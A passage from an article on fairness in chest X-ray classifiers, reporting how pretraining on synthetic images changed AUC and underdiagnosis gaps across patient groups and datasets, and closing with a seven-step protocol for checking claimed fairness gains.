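| CheXpert | 0.700 → 0.732 | 0.114 → 0.085 | 0.434 → 0.346 |
| NIH | 0.661 → 0.726 | 0.210 → 0.168 | 0.349 → 0.269 |
| PadChest | 0.721 → 0.781 | 0.295 → 0.315 | 0.603 → 0.490 |

The AUC rose for all eight groups in all four collections. It also rose on a fifth collection, VinDr, which had too few patient records to compare groups. With patients grouped by sex and race instead, only Asian women in MIMIC-CXR showed no significant gain.

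The effect on gaps was less consistent. On PadChest, every group's AUC rose, but the gap by sex and age widened because the better-served groups gained more. The AUC gap by sex and race stayed at 0.149 on MIMIC-CXR and fell from 0.051 to 0.038 on CheXpert, a change smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The underdiagnosis gap narrowed in every comparison but was still 27 to 52 percentage points between age and sex groups. Training on the synthetic images alone gave the smallest underdiagnosis gaps by sex and age, but a lower overall AUC than pretraining followed by real images.

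The synthetic images do not add new patients. The generator can produce 40 times as many X-rays of Asian patients, but it learned about their chests mainly from the few thousand real ones. Moroianu and colleagues found that the pretrained classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real images to match the comparison model trained on 66,000. This comparison understates how much real data the method needs, because the generator was trained on about 68,000 real X-rays from the same hospital. The method also does not correct any errors in the diagnosis labels, which software extracted from reports.

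### A protocol for judging a claimed gain

Developers can use these steps to check whether min-max training, or an alternative, has helped the patients it was meant to help.

1. Split the data by patient, so that nobody has images or records in more than one set.
2. Compare the method with ERM and balanced sampling, and tune all of them equally hard, including the strength of regularisation. Add ERM with group thresholds if the claimed gain concerns missed diagnoses.
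3. Decide on the groups, the metric and the rule for choosing the final model before looking at any results. Choose the model and its thresholds on validation patients, and use the test patients only for the final score.
4. Report the loss, the AUC and the number of ill patients for every group, on both the training and test sets. If the worst group's result did not improve even in training, the method failed to do its job there. If it improved only in training, the likely causes are memorisation or too few patients.
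5. Repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds and several splits, since seeds alone do not reveal sampling error. Give an interval for the difference between two methods on the same test patients, and resample whole patients to calculate it.
6. Check calibration in every group, and count the missed diagnoses and false alarms in each at the threshold that doctors will use. Do not count levelling down as a gain.
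7. Test the finished model at another hospital without changing its parameters or thresholds. Check some of the diagnoses there against a source other than the one that supplied the training labels, such as a second reading of the images or a later confirmed diagnosis.
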